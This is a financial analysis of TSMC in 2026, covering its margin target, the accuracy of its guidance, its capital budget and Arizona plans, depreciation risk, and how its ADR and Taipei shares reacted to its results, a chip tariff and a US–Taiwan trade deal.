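"Through the cycle" means that the target must hold on average over good and bad years. In early 2026 TSMC's factories were unusually full. Huang expected capacity for A14, the node due in 2028, to cost even more to build than N2 capacity. He also expected the factories abroad to reduce the margin more, and tools, materials and labour to keep getting more expensive.

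A rough calculation shows how much room the target leaves. It starts from the third-quarter gross margin of 66.4% and assumes that depreciation is 42% of production costs, as in 2025:

- If the drag from factories abroad grows from 2 points to 3.5, the margin falls by 1.5 points.
- If the US dollar loses 10% against the New Taiwan dollar, it falls by another 3–4 points.
- If sales drop by a fifth while the number of machines stays the same, it falls by about 3.5 points.

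All three together would bring the margin down to about 58%. Reaching 56% would take a further setback, such as another large rise in depreciation. The 56% target is therefore closer to the margin TSMC might earn in a poor year than to the average it should expect. It is also almost the same as the 56.1% TSMC earned in 2024.

Jeff Su said in April that the target covers 2024 to 2029. TSMC's gross margin was 59.9% in 2025 and should be about 66.5% in 2026. For the six years to average only 56%, the margin would have to fall to an average of about 51% from 2027 to 2029.

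TSMC treats its target for return on equity (profit as a share of shareholders' money in the company) the same way. It aims for a percentage in the high twenties, but the actual figure was 35.4% in 2025 and 45.5% in the third quarter of 2026.

Analysts have pressed TSMC on its gross margin target. In April Bruce Lu of Goldman Sachs recalled asking the previous year why the target was not higher than "53% and above". Wei had told him to concentrate on the "above". Jim Fontanelli of Arete Research asked whether the very high profits elsewhere in the AI supply chain would change TSMC's thinking, and Huang said the company would report any change when it made one. In July Gokul Hariharan of JPMorgan noted that TSMC was no longer the most profitable chip manufacturer. Wei admitted to envying a memory company's gross margin of 86%, and said he would be happy with 68%, slightly more than the 67.7%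 TSMC had just reported.

Wei says TSMC is holding back because its customers have to succeed in their own markets, so it will not suddenly multiply its prices as the memory makers have. TSMC probably also has a more self-interested reason, since it negotiates prices with its customers and a public target of 66% would make it harder to ask for more.

### TSMC's forecasting record

"We used to be conservative, you know that," Wei told analysts in January when discussing the 25% growth rate. The 2026 results support his claim, but they cover only one year, and results from earlier quarters are more mixed.

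In January 2025 TSMC forecast first-quarter revenue of US$25.0–25.8 billion and a gross margin of 57–59%. The forecast was accurate, with revenue of US$25.5 billion, just above the midpoint, and a margin of 58.8%. By the third quarter, results had begun to exceed the forecasts. TSMC's *Q3 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2025) describes revenue as slightly ahead of guidance, and the gross margin was two percentage points above its forecast range. In the fourth quarter, revenue rose 1.9%, whereas TSMC had forecast a fall of about 1%.

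From the fourth quarter of 2025 to the third quarter of 2026, revenue beat the midpoint of TSMC's quarterly forecasts by 1.5–3.4%, or 2.4% on average. If the same happens in the fourth quarter of 2026, revenue will be about US$54.6 billion and growth for the year about 45%. TSMC's forecasts for three months ahead therefore need a small upward correction. The error in the January forecast for the full year was more than four times as large.

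However, these quarters aren't independent tests, because in all of them customers wanted more advanced chips than TSMC could make. When every wafer has a buyer, any improvement in output becomes extra revenue, and almost nothing can push sales far below the forecast. In a weak market, sales can easily fall short of it.

TSMC had such a market in 2023, when its third-quarter revenue was 14.6% lower in US dollars than a year earlier (TSMC, 2023). In New Taiwan dollars, revenue fell 10.8% but net profit fell 24.9%, because the cost of the machines did not fall with the orders. Three years later, quarterly revenue was 2.7 times as large, but TSMC's forecasts since 2025 have not been tested in a similar downturn.

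It's also unclear how much of the low forecasting was deliberate. A company has good reason to forecast less than it expects, since investors tend to punish a missed forecast more than they reward a beaten one. TSMC's repeated overestimates of its overheads and its April forecast of "above 30%" both fit this explanation. But TSMC also changed expensive plans during the year. In April it said it was adding N3 factories, although it does not normally expand a node that has reached its planned capacity, and in July it raised its capital budget. If it had privately expected 44% growth all along, it would probably have made those decisions earlier.

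The January forecast of close to 30% was therefore probably low both because TSMC was cautious and because later events really surprised it. It was most useful as a low estimate of what TSMC could sell if its factories stayed full. Wei's statement that capacity was "very tight" was the best evidence that they would, and so the best reason to expect more than 30%. There is no similar reason to raise the forecasts to 2029, because they depend more on whether cloud companies keep increasing their spending for three more years than on how many wafers TSMC can get from its machines. TSMC's record of beating its quarterly guidance is no evidence of whether those companies will.

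## Judging the US$52–56 billion capital budget

TSMC spent US$29.8 billion on factories and equipment in 2024 and US$40.9 billion in 2025. For 2026 it set a capital budget of US$52–56 billion. The midpoint, US$54 billion, was 32% more than it spent in 2025 and 17% more than the US$46 billion analysts expected. The bottom of the range was still 13% above their forecast.

On TSMC's January call, Wendell Huang said how the company would divide the money:

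| | Share of budget | US$ billion at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced processes | 70–80% | 38–43 |
| Specialty processes, such as those for image sensors | about 10% | about 5 |
| Advanced packaging, testing, mask-making and other items | 10–20% | 5–11 |

Masks are the patterned plates through which light prints a circuit onto a wafer. The range in the last row is wide because TSMC wants to be able to shift money as needs change. When Evelyn Yu of Goldman Sachs asked in July for a separate packaging figure, C.C. Wei said that the company buys whichever machines are limiting production. Chip testers were unexpectedly scarce at the time.

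### Whether the budget was an exceptional bet

Gokul Hariharan of JPMorgan described the plan in January as a very big step up in TSMC's commitment to new capacity. In dollars it was. The midpoint was more than half of the US$101 billion that TSMC had spent in the previous three years together. But TSMC's sales had also grown, so a better test is capital spending as a share of sales, which analysts call capital intensity:

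| | Capital spending (US$ billion) | Sales (US$ billion) | Share of sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–2023 | 96 | 202 | 48% |
| 2024 | 29.8 | 90.1 | 33% |
| 2025 | 40.9 | 122.4 | 33% |
| 2026, January forecasts | 54 | 159.1 | 34% |

The January budget was ordinary as a share of sales. TSMC planned to spend about the same share as in the two previous years, and a much smaller share than in 2021–2023. Those three years included a downturn, in which TSMC's profits fell but remained large.

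The ratio makes the budget look a little safer than it was, though. It relies on TSMC's forecast of 30% growth, and if sales had stayed at their 2025 level, the share would have been 44%. It also compares 2026 sales, which come from factories TSMC paid for years ago, with spending on factories whose chips will mostly be sold from 2028. Whether US$54 billion was too much therefore depends on sales in 2028 and later.

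### How long the money takes to become chips

Brett Simpson of Arete Research asked in January whether the budget would balance supply and demand in 2027. Wei said it wouldn't. A new factory takes two to three years to build, so the 2026 budget would add almost nothing to output in 2026 and only a little in 2027. TSMC was aiming to increase supply in 2028 and 2029, when Wei hoped the gap with demand would narrow. The small increase in 2027 would presumably come from machines that TSMC is installing in buildings it has already finished.

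The same delay helps explain the shortage in 2026. TSMC paid for much of the capacity opening that year in 2023 and 2024, when its capital spending was flat at about US$30 billion a year. It had little reason to spend more in 2023, because its sales were falling. But building too little also costs a foundry money, though the loss is harder to see than idle machines because orders it can't fill never appear in its accounts.

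Until the new factories open, TSMC is relying on more output from existing ones, including converted N5 machines, and on the N2 equipment it is installing in Hsinchu and Kaohsiung, Taiwan. In 张's transcript of the October call, Wei expected yearly capacity for the N2 family to more than double in 2027.

TSMC is also adding N3 factories, but none is due to start production in time to fill orders for 2026. On the April call, Wei listed three, due to start production in Tainan, Taiwan, in the first half of 2027, in Arizona in the second half of 2027 and in Japan in 2028. In October he added a second new factory in Tainan, due to start in the first half of 2028.

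#### The Arizona schedule

Arizona is TSMC's largest site outside Taiwan. In January the plans there had reached very different stages:

| | Position in January 2026 |
|---|---|
| First factory | In volume production since the fourth quarter of 2024 |
| Second factory | Building finished, machines to go in during 2026, production in the second half of 2027 |
| Third factory | Under construction |
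| Fourth factory and first packaging factory | TSMC applying for permits |
| Later factories | Second large piece of land just bought |

TSMC had already brought the second factory's schedule forward in January, and by October it expected production to start in the third quarter of 2027. Wei said the first factory's defect rate was almost equal to Taiwan's, which removes one common doubt about the site, though its costs are still higher.

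Hariharan asked when Arizona would hold 20% or 30% of TSMC's most advanced capacity. Jeff Su confirmed that the company had spoken of around 30% for N2 and newer nodes once the site was complete, but Wei gave no date. Most of the new capacity is still going to Taiwan. In October Wei said TSMC would build 13 advanced-chip and packaging factories there over the next few years, and five or six abroad.

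### Whether TSMC can pay for it

Operating cash flow is the cash a business brings in before it pays for new factories and machines. At a foundry, it usually exceeds profit, because depreciation lowers profit without using cash that year. When its factory is full, Harbour Chips reports a net profit of US$200 million but has an operating cash flow of US$300 million, because its US$100 million of depreciation is for machines it has already bought. Free cash flow is what remains after capital spending.

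In 2025 TSMC's operating cash flow was NT$2,275 billion and its free cash flow NT$1,003 billion. It paid NT$467 billion of that in dividends. At the end of the year it held NT$3.1 trillion (US$98 billion) in cash and securities, though it also had bonds to repay.

A simple test of the 2026 budget is to assume that operating cash flow doesn't grow at all:

| NT$ billion | |
|---|---|
| Operating cash flow, as in 2025 | 2,275 |
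| Capital budget of US$54 billion, at NT$31.6 to the US dollar | −1,706 |
| Dividends of NT$23 per share, the promised minimum | −596 |
| **Left over** | **−27** |

The shortfall is less than 1% of TSMC's reserves. If operating cash flow had halved, the budget and dividends would have used about NT$1.2 trillion of reserves a year, and the reserves would have lasted more than two and a half years. TSMC could also have borrowed money or cut its spending.

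Cash flow grew quickly. In the first nine months of 2026, TSMC's operations brought in about NT$2,400 billion, and it spent NT$1,290 billion on factories and equipment. That left more free cash flow than in all of 2025. By the end of September its cash and securities had risen to NT$4 trillion, or US$126 billion. TSMC was therefore never likely to run short of money, and the more serious risk is that it builds factories it can't fill.

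### What happens if sales fall short

TSMC depreciates machinery over five years. If it spent the whole US$54 billion on machinery, that would add US$10.8 billion to annual depreciation once everything was in use, regardless of how many chips TSMC sold.

Most of the new capacity is due in 2028 and 2029, so the table compares the charge with possible sales in 2029. The first row uses the US$275 billion implied by TSMC's forecast of 25% growth a year. The last column assumes that TSMC spends US$54 billion every year for five years, which would bring the yearly charge to US$54 billion.

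| Sales in 2029 | Charge from the 2026 budget alone, as a share of sales | Charge from five such budgets |
|---|---|---|
| US$275 billion, as forecast | 3.9% | 19.6% |
| US$220 billion, a fifth lower | 4.9% | 24.5% |
| US$159 billion, no growth after 2026 | 6.8% | 33.9% |

A single year's budget can't lower TSMC's gross margin much. If sales were a fifth below the forecast, the fixed charge from the 2026 budget would take one more percentage point off the margin. If sales didn't grow after 2026, it would take off about three. Five such budgets in a row would take off five more points in the first case and 14 in the second.

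In 2025, depreciation in TSMC's production costs was 16.7% of revenue and its gross margin was 59.9%. If depreciation rose to 33.9% of revenue, the bottom right-hand figure, and nothing else changed, the gross margin would fall to about 43%. TSMC would still make money, but far less than its shareholders have come to expect.

These estimates are high. TSMC spent US$167 billion in the five years to 2025, and a fifth of that is US$33 billion, but its production costs for 2025 included only about US$20.5 billion of depreciation. Buildings are depreciated over more years than machines, and some of the machines weren't in use yet.

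#### Why depreciation rises slowly

Huang forecast that depreciation would rise by a high-teens percentage in 2026, mainly because of N2. An 18% rise would be about NT$115 billion, or US$3.6 billion. Most of the increase comes from machines that TSMC bought before 2026. The January budget will mainly affect the accounts later, as the new factories start up.

Even then, total depreciation won't rise by the full US$10.8 billion, because older machines will be reaching the end of their five-year depreciation period. TSMC spent an average of US$33 billion a year in 2021 and 2022. If machines from the 2026 budget replace machines from one of those years in the accounts, the yearly charge rises by a fifth of the difference in spending, or about US$4 billion. Haas Liu of Bank of America pointed out in April that some N3 equipment would be fully depreciated by 2027. Huang replied that margins on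 a node are generally very high after that.

The relief would be smaller in a slump, when TSMC might have idle old machines as well as idle new ones.

#### How far TSMC's planning reduces the risk

TSMC has some protection because it doesn't commit all the money at once. It can put up a building and decide later which machines to install. In January, its second factory in Japan was already under construction, but Wei said the technology and schedule would depend on customers and the market. TSMC had chosen N3 by April, but it could have waited if demand had weakened.

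TSMC also learns its customers' plans early. Wei said in July that developing a technology, designing products for it and building up production takes more than five years in total, so TSMC has a good idea of what its customers intend to make. These plans are better evidence of which chips customers will want than of how many they will want.

TSMC's spending in the last downturn suggests that it doesn't cut its capital budget much when sales fall. In 2021 it planned to spend US$100 billion over three years, and it spent about US$96 billion. In 2023, with sales falling, it spent about US$30 billion, only 8% less than its average for the previous two years. That was probably wise, given the shortage that followed, but it means investors shouldn't count on a quick cut next time.

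TSMC's executives have also changed their account of how competition affects the budget. In April Sunny Lin of UBS asked whether TSMC would spend more to keep customers from going elsewhere. Wei said it planned capacity to meet its customers' demand, not in response to competitors. In July, when Hariharan asked a similar question, Wei said TSMC always considered the competition. By October he was saying the company did not intend to leave business to others. A foundry that wants every order is more likely to overbuild than one that turns some away.

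TSMC also hasn't published a rule for when it would stop. At the shareholders' meeting in June, a shareholder asked when capital spending would level off and which market signals would lead TSMC to reduce it. The Taiwanese news site TechNews (2026) reported that Wei wasn't sure when, but was highly confident about the next few years because of forecasts from customers and from their customers.

### How the budget changed during 2026

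TSMC updated the budget on each of its next three calls:

| | 2026 capital budget | Share of forecast sales at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| January | US$52–56 billion | 34% |
| April | "towards the high end" of US$52–56 billion | about 35% (at US$56 billion) |
| July | US$60–64 billion | 36% |
| October | US$60–64 billion | 35% |

Wei said in April that the wording had changed because demand was stronger and TSMC was asking its suppliers to deliver equipment sooner. Earlier delivery moves up the payment for a machine without adding to the number TSMC buys, so part of the April increase may have been spending brought forward from 2027.

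The July increase was larger, at US$8 billion or 15%. When Felix Pan of KGI Securities asked the reason on TSMC's July call, Wei again put growing demand first, but added that tools had become more expensive. TSMC hasn't said how much of the US$8 billion was due to higher prices. A 5% rise in the price of everything in a US$54 billion budget would add about US$2.7 billion, a third of the increase. Morningstar saw the increase as a response to cloud companies raising their budgets for 2027, and lifted its forecasts of TSMC's capital spending for 2026 to 2030 by an average of 22%.

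If Morningstar is right about the cause, the timing doesn't match. The cloud companies had raised their budgets for the next year, but most of the factories TSMC was starting to pay for would open a year or two after that and need orders for many years.

In October TSMC raised its sales forecast but left the capital budget unchanged, as Focus Taiwan reported. Its actual spending suggests why it had no need to go higher:

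| | Capital spending (US$ billion) |
|---|---|
| First quarter | 11.1 |
| Second quarter | 15.7 |
| Third quarter | 13.8 |
| **First nine months** | **40.6** |
| Needed in the fourth quarter to reach US$60–64 billion | 19.4–23.4 |

TSMC would have to spend 24% more in the fourth quarter than in its highest-spending quarter so far this year to reach even the bottom of the range. If it spends at its average rate for the first nine months, the total will be US$54.1 billion, almost the midpoint of the January budget. Payments for machines can bunch at the end of a year, so spending may still reach the higher budget. But suppliers may be unable to deliver fast enough. In July Huang saw no bottlenecks in TSMC's expansion, but in October he acknowledged that equipment was in short supply. A total below US$60 billion would therefore not show that demand had weakened.

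In April, Huang told Sunny Lin that TSMC's revenue had grown faster than its capital spending in the past few years, that this would continue if the company did its job right, and that he expected no sudden surge in capital intensity. Revenue did grow faster in 2024, when sales recovered and spending hardly changed. But in 2025 spending grew by 37% and sales by 36%. If TSMC meets its July budget, spending will grow by 47–56% in 2026 and sales by about 44%. Spending would then outpace sales again, contrary to what Huang described, though this wouldn't be a surge in capital intensity.

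#### The larger plan for Arizona

The extra US$100 billion that TSMC announced in July brought its planned investment in Arizona to US$265 billion. Wei said the new money would probably pay for at least four more factories, including packaging. The total is more than four times TSMC's entire capital budget for 2026, so TSMC can't spend it soon without neglecting Taiwan.

Mehdi Hosseini of Susquehanna asked whether TSMC would spend the US$100 billion over three years or five. Wei said TSMC had a plan but no firm schedule, because the pace would depend on the market and on customers. The announcement is therefore much weaker evidence of future spending than the yearly budget is. It mainly shows where TSMC intends to build if demand holds.

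By October TSMC was looking beyond Arizona. Wei said it had sent a team to assess sites in Texas. It was also discussing whether it could use capacity at Elon Musk's planned Terafab factory, provided TSMC ran the plant. Using someone else's building could save TSMC some money and time, but the talks had produced no agreement.

#### Spending after 2026

TSMC gives no budget for later years. In January Bruce Lu of Goldman Sachs suggested US$200 billion for the next three years, twice the three-year plan of 2021. Huang said only that spending would be "significantly higher" than the US$101 billion of the previous three years. In July he changed that to "even more significantly higher", and in October he said it was too early to give figures beyond 2026.

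Analysts have filled the gap with their own forecasts for 2027, which 张 collects. The table compares them with US$213 billion, TSMC's 2027 sales if they stay at the level forecast for the fourth quarter of 2026:

| | Capital spending in 2027 (US$ billion) | Share of US$213 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Average of Bloomberg's survey | 75 | 35% |
| Goldman Sachs | 85 | 40% |
| UBS | 90 | 42% |

Lu's US$200 billion looks realistic based on the survey average. If TSMC met its current budget, it would spend US$137 billion in 2026 and 2027 and need only US$63 billion more in 2028 to reach Lu's figure. To spend the US$90 billion that UBS forecasts and keep capital spending at 35% of sales, TSMC would have to sell about US$257 billion of chips in 2027, 46% more than in 2026. If it sold less, it would be spending a larger share of its sales on new factories than at any time since 2023.

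## Measuring the market reaction

TSMC's ADR rose 4.4% in New York on 15 January 2026, and its ordinary shares rose 3.0% in Taipei the next day. Judging how much of these gains came from the results requires knowing when each market was open and what else investors had just learned.

### The order of trading

The Taipei exchange closes at 13:30, half an hour before TSMC's call began, so investors in Europe and New York could respond first. The table also includes two US policy announcements that might have moved the same shares:

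| Taipei time | New York time | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 15 January, 05:36 | 14 January, 16:36 | Press reports details of a US chip tariff |
| 09:00–13:30 | 20:00–00:30 | Taipei trades, and TSMC falls 1.2% |
| 14:00 | 15 January, 01:00 | TSMC's call begins |
| 16:00 | 03:00 | Amsterdam opens |
| 22:30 | 09:30 | New York opens |
| 16 January, by 04:13 | by 15:13 | US announces a trade deal with Taiwan |
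| 05:00 | 16:00 | New York closes with the ADR up 4.4% |
| 09:00–13:30 | 20:00–00:30 | Taipei trades, and TSMC rises 3.0% |

TSMC closed in Taipei at NT$1,690 on the 15th. Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan shares end down ahead of TSMC investor conference* (2026) quotes an analyst who attributed that day's fall to investors taking profits and waiting for the figures. TSMC closed at a record NT$1,740 on the 16th, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiex up almost 2% as TSMC boosted by strong results* (2026).

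The rises of 4.4% and 3.0% don't cover the same period. The ADR's rise is measured from its New York close on 14 January, before the Taipei shares fell on the 15th. Focus Taiwan reported that TSMC closed in Taipei at NT$1,710 on the 14th, so its shares there gained only 1.8% over the next two sessions.

The ADR therefore became more expensive relative to the five ordinary shares it represents. Those shares cost about US$276 at the Taipei close on 16 January, while the ADR had closed at US$341.64, a premium of 24%, up from 21% two days earlier. Such a gap can persist because Taiwanese rules limit the conversion of ordinary shares into new ADRs. The gap narrowed slightly on the next trading day, 19 January, when TSMC closed at NT$1,760 in Taipei, according to Focus Taiwan's *New TSMC high pushes Taiwan shares to record close* (2026).

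### Why press figures differ

News reports gave several different figures for the same share on the same day, mostly because they quoted prices at different times:

| 15 January 2026 | During the day | New York close |
|---|---|---|
| KLA (chip inspection equipment) | +9.4% at midday | +7.7% |
| Applied Materials (chipmaking equipment) | +6–8% at the opening | +5.7% |
| ASML, New York listing | about +6% at the opening | +5.4% |
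| TSMC's ADR | +4.3% at the opening, about +7% at midday | +4.4% |
| Nvidia | about +3% at midday | +2.1% |
| PHLX index of chip companies | +3.9% at its highest | +1.8% |
| S&P 500 index of large US companies | | +0.3% |

The closing figures come from Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* (2026) and an AP report in Newsday (2026). Zakomoldina's *TSMC's report boosted chipmakers' shares. What do investors expect from them?* takes the opening moves from the US financial weekly Barron's, including a 6–8% rise for Lam Research, another equipment maker. MNI's *Midday Equities Roundup* quotes KLA near its peak. At 11:11, Schaeffer's *AI Stock Hits Record Highs After Blowout Earnings Report* (2026) put TSMC's ADR at US$348.64, up 6.6%, which was one and a half times its gain at the close.

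The reaction of ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, is also hard to measure because its shares trade in both Amsterdam and New York. RTÉ's *ASML tops $500 billion market cap as TSMC plans to spend more* gives a rise of 5.4% in the European morning, while Wu and Savov give 7.6%, also in Europe. The 5.4% in the table comes from a different exchange at a different time of day and matches RTÉ's figure only by coincidence.

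Closing prices are the safest for comparison, because they all refer to the same moment and include the whole day's trading.

### Removing the effect of the wider market

Some of a share's rise may come from news that lifts all shares. On 15 January, for example, oil prices fell sharply and US economic data were better than expected. The usual correction is to estimate how much the share would have risen with the market and subtract that amount.

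The estimate uses a number called beta, which is how far a share typically moves, in percent, when the market moves 1%. Options Analysis Suite's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company Limited (TSM) Expected Move* (2026) gives a beta of 1.44 for TSMC's ADR. The S&P 500 rose 0.26% before rounding, so the calculation is:

| | |
|---|---|
| Actual rise in the ADR | 4.44% |
| Rise expected from the market (1.44 × 0.26%) | 0.37% |
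| **Left for TSMC's own news** | **4.07%** |

This beta dates from November 2026. One calculated in January might have been different, but that would hardly change the answer, which is 4.2% with a beta of 1 and 3.9% with a beta of 2.

The choice of market index matters more. Subtracting the chip index's 1.8% rise would leave only 2.6%, and it would remove some of the effect being measured, because TSMC is part of that index and its results lifted many of the other members. The S&P 500 has the same problem on a smaller scale because Nvidia is one of its largest members.

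A rise of about 4% was large for TSMC but not extraordinary. *TSMC Q4 Preview*, from the share-trading platform Moomoo, put the ADR's past volatility at 31.25% a year. Dividing by 16, roughly the square root of the number of trading days in a year, gives a typical daily move of about 2%.

### What option prices had implied

Option prices show how large a move traders expected. A call option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price, and a put option is the right to sell it at one. Suppose a share in Harbour Chips costs US$100 just before the company's results, a call at US$100 costs US$2.70, and a put at US$100 costs US$2.60. Someone who buys both options pays US$5.30 and makes money only if the share moves by more than 5.3% in either direction. Traders treat that 5.3% as the expected move.

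Barchart's *Option Volatility And Earnings Report For January 12* (2026) used this method for TSMC's ADR and also got 5.3%, or about US$17. The ADR actually gained US$14.53, slightly less than options had implied. It had been up about 7% at midday, more than the implied move.

The comparison slightly understates the reaction, because the 5.3% covered every day until the options expired, not just the day of the results. Shares also normally stay within the range that options imply. Barchart's *Option Volatility And Earnings Report For January 20* (2026) lists nine companies that reported that week, and the shares of six stayed within their ranges. Moomoo's *Head-scratcher* (2026) found that TSMC's ADR had moved more than options implied after only three of the company's previous 14 reports.

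The reaction was also unremarkable for a January report, when TSMC gives its first forecasts for the year. According to Options AI's *QuickStrike Trade*, the ADR rose 6.4% on the day of the report in 2023, 9.8% in 2024 and 3.9% in 2025.

### Which part of the report moved the shares

Fourth-quarter sales can't have been the reason, since they were already public from TSMC's monthly figures. According to Moomoo, analysts' average forecast by 12 January was NT$1,046 billion, exactly what TSMC reported. The same page gave an average forecast of US$32.38 billion, which analysts had evidently not updated for the monthly figures. Sales of US$33.73 billion were 4% above that outdated average, which may be why Schaeffer's called revenue much better than expected.

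TSMC's profit beat the LSEG estimate by about NT$27 billion, or NT$1 per share, which is small next to the NT$50 rise in its Taipei shares. The extra profit could explain the rise only if investors expected it to continue. In *Add Some Good Tech News, and Up We Go*, written for the broker Interactive Brokers, Sosnick (2026) points out that 75–85% of large companies beat the profit consensus in a typical quarter. He argues that a beat is necessary for a rally but not enough to cause one.

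#### The capital budget

Sosnick attributes the share's rise to the capital budget, which was much larger than analysts had expected. He reasons that only a thriving company can afford such spending, and that the money will go to its suppliers.

The closing prices fit this account. KLA, Applied Materials and ASML, which sell machines to TSMC, all rose more than TSMC, and Nvidia, which buys chips from it, rose less. KLA's gain is the weakest evidence of the three because Wells Fargo and Morgan Stanley raised their ratings of its shares that day. Applied Materials and ASML together rose only about one percentage point more than TSMC.

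Investors were also looking well beyond 2026. A 5.4% rise in ASML's share price added about US$26 billion to the company's value, more than three times the US$8 billion by which the midpoint of TSMC's budget exceeded expectations. ASML would receive only part of that US$8 billion, and only some of what it received would be profit. RTÉ reports that Citi analysts thought the budget improved ASML's prospects into 2027 and beyond.

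Share prices already reflected some of the good news. Moomoo said before the results that equipment shares had been rising partly on bets that TSMC would spend more. ASML had gained about 18% in January before TSMC reported. The move on the 15th therefore shows only how much the budget exceeded what investors expected.

#### The sales forecast

The equipment makers' gains are good evidence of what moved their own shares but weaker evidence of what moved TSMC's, because the budget is a cost to TSMC. TSMC also forecast sales growth of close to 30% for 2026, and analysts had expected about 25%, according to Moomoo. The forecast therefore puts 2026 sales about 4% above what analysts had expected (1.30 ÷ 1.25 = 1.04). If margins and the price investors pay for each dollar of profit stayed the same, the ADR should also rise by about 4%, and it rose by almost exactly that much.

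We can't tell from the timing of the share price moves which forecast investors reacted to, because TSMC announced its sales and capital spending forecasts before trading opened in Amsterdam or New York. Investors may not have separated the two either. A company that expects to sell more chips builds more factories, so both forecasts were signs that TSMC had become more confident about demand.

### The chip tariff and the trade deal

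Two US government decisions make the market reaction to the earnings harder to measure. One was the 25% duty that President Trump imposed on certain advanced chips on 14 January. Supply Chain Dive reports that it took effect on the 15th and mainly covered chips such as Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. According to the White House proclamation, it did not apply to chips for US data centres. Research and many consumer products were also exempt. Zakomoldina reports that Barron's thought this narrow scope had helped chip shares.

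*White House Details Chip Import Tariff Order Under Section 232* (Clifford, 2026) reported the details after New York had closed on the 14th, so investors there traded on the tariff and TSMC's results at the same time. But Taipei had a full session between the two announcements, and TSMC fell 1.2%. Relief about the tariff evidently didn't lift TSMC in Taipei, though it may have helped Nvidia, whose chips the tariff covered.

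The other decision was a trade deal with Taiwan. Its main terms, from MLex's *US, Taiwan sign semiconductor trade deal* (2026), Kapoor (2026), in *US, Taiwan reach trade deal with lower tariffs*, and Focus Taiwan, were:

- The US would cut its general tariff on Taiwanese goods from 20% to 15%, and chip tariffs on Taiwan would also not exceed 15%.
- Taiwanese companies would invest US$250 billion in the US, and Taiwan would back new investment with US$250 billion in credit guarantees.
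- Companies building chip factories in the US could import up to 2.5 times the new capacity duty-free.

Much of this was not yet final. Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, said the two sides had signed a memorandum on investment, but a formal trade pact would follow and some rates and quotas were still undecided.

The deal was announced too late to explain the rise in New York. MLex logged the official statement at 15:13 New York time. Reuters' *US, Taiwan reach trade deal focused on semiconductors, Commerce Department says* (2026) is stamped 1:24 PM, without a time zone. The ADR had opened 4.3% higher, nearly all of its final gain, and it fell back in the afternoon. Investors may still have anticipated the deal, which Wu and Savov had called imminent.

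Briefing.com linked the afternoon fall in chip shares to US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick's remark that chip companies without US production would probably face a 100% tariff. TSMC already had a factory in Arizona, so the threat was aimed mainly at others. Briefing.com also thought investors were due to take some profits, since the chip index had gained more than 12% in two weeks.

#### The effect in Taipei

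The deal is a much better explanation for part of the rise in Taipei, where investors learned of both the deal and TSMC's results between one trading session and the next. Alex Huang, an analyst at Mega International Investment Services, told Focus Taiwan that both contributed to the rise.

The rest of the Taiwanese market gives a rough idea of how much the deal contributed. The Taiex, Taipei's main share index, rose 1.9%, or 598 points, but TSMC makes up over 40% of the index and contributed about 400 of those points. The remaining 198 points amount to a rise of about 1.1% for the other companies, so TSMC outperformed them by 1.8 percentage points. Subtracting the full index's rise from TSMC's would give a lead of only 1.0 percentage point.

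The 1.1% reflects TSMC's results as well as the trade deal, because the results also helped its suppliers and some competitors. UMC, a smaller Taiwanese foundry, rose 7.0%. But Huang said machinery companies, which have little to do with AI chips, welcomed the lower tariff. One of them, Hiwin, rose 3.1%.

### How analysts changed their valuations

Analysts usually publish a target price, which is what they expect a share to be worth in about a year. Before the results, targets for TSMC's ADR ranged from about US$210 to US$500 and averaged US$366, according to Moomoo. Such a valuation can be simple. The same article multiplies an expected 2026 profit of US$12.50 per ADR by 30, a multiple the author chose, to get US$375. A multiple of 25 would give US$313, below the price at the time.

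The clearest changes on the day itself were two new ratings for KLA, from Wells Fargo with a target of US$1,600 and from Morgan Stanley with a target of US$1,697. KLA's shares jumped that day to close at US$1,545, which left the targets only 4% and 10% above the closing price.

Some analysts had changed their forecasts before TSMC reported. According to Moomoo, Goldman Sachs had raised its 2027 forecast for CoWoS by 40%, to almost 2.2 million wafers. CoWoS is TSMC's main technology for packaging AI processors with their memory. A revision like this can move the share price before the results and reduce the reaction on the day.

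### Why the ADR fell in July

In July 2026 TSMC again raised its sales forecast and its capital budget, but its ADR fell. The surprises were almost the same size as in January:

| | January | July |
|---|---|---|
| Capital budget (midpoint) compared with analysts' forecast | +17% | +16% |
| Forecast sales for 2026 compared with analysts' forecast | +4% | +4% |
| Next quarter's forecast gross margin (midpoint) compared with the latest result | +1.7 points | −1.7 points |
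| ADR | rose 4.4% | fell about 3% |

The July comparisons use analysts' averages from *TSMC postQ*, an S&P Global report (Qasim and Tyagi, 2026). The size of the fall is uncertain. Options AI gives 2.8%, but measures it from the close on 16 July, after New York had already had a full session to react to the results, to the close on the 17th. MacroMicro, a research firm, also describes a fall after the results.

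The main difference is in the margin. TSMC told investors in both January and July that it would spend more, but in January it expected to earn more on each sale, and in July it expected N2 to lower its margin. Qasim and Tyagi say investors focused on the higher spending and the effect of N2. They also note that second-quarter revenue from N2 was about 51% below analysts' forecasts.

This explanation is incomplete, because analysts had already expected a margin of about 66% for the third quarter. Part of the profit surprise also came from a gain on TSMC's Vanguard shares. Earnings of NT$27.25 per share were 13% above the consensus of NT$24.02 that MacroMicro cites, but would have been 4% above it without that gain.

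Analysts reacted differently from the market. After the July results, they raised their average 2026 sales forecast by 4.1%, to US$171.6 billion, and raised their profit forecasts, but lowered their free cash flow forecasts because of the larger capital budget. A share price can fall while profit forecasts rise if investors worry more about what happens after the forecast period or want more of the profit in cash.

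Higher spending can't be the whole reason for the weaker reactions later in the year. In October TSMC raised its sales forecast but not its capital budget, and the ADR still fell 1.8% on the day, according to Options AI.

On 20 November the ADR stood at US$321.26, according to Options Analysis Suite, 6% below its close on 15 January, although TSMC's quarterly profit had risen by half in the meantime. The ADR's price fell from about 32 times the past year's profit in January to about 21 times in November.
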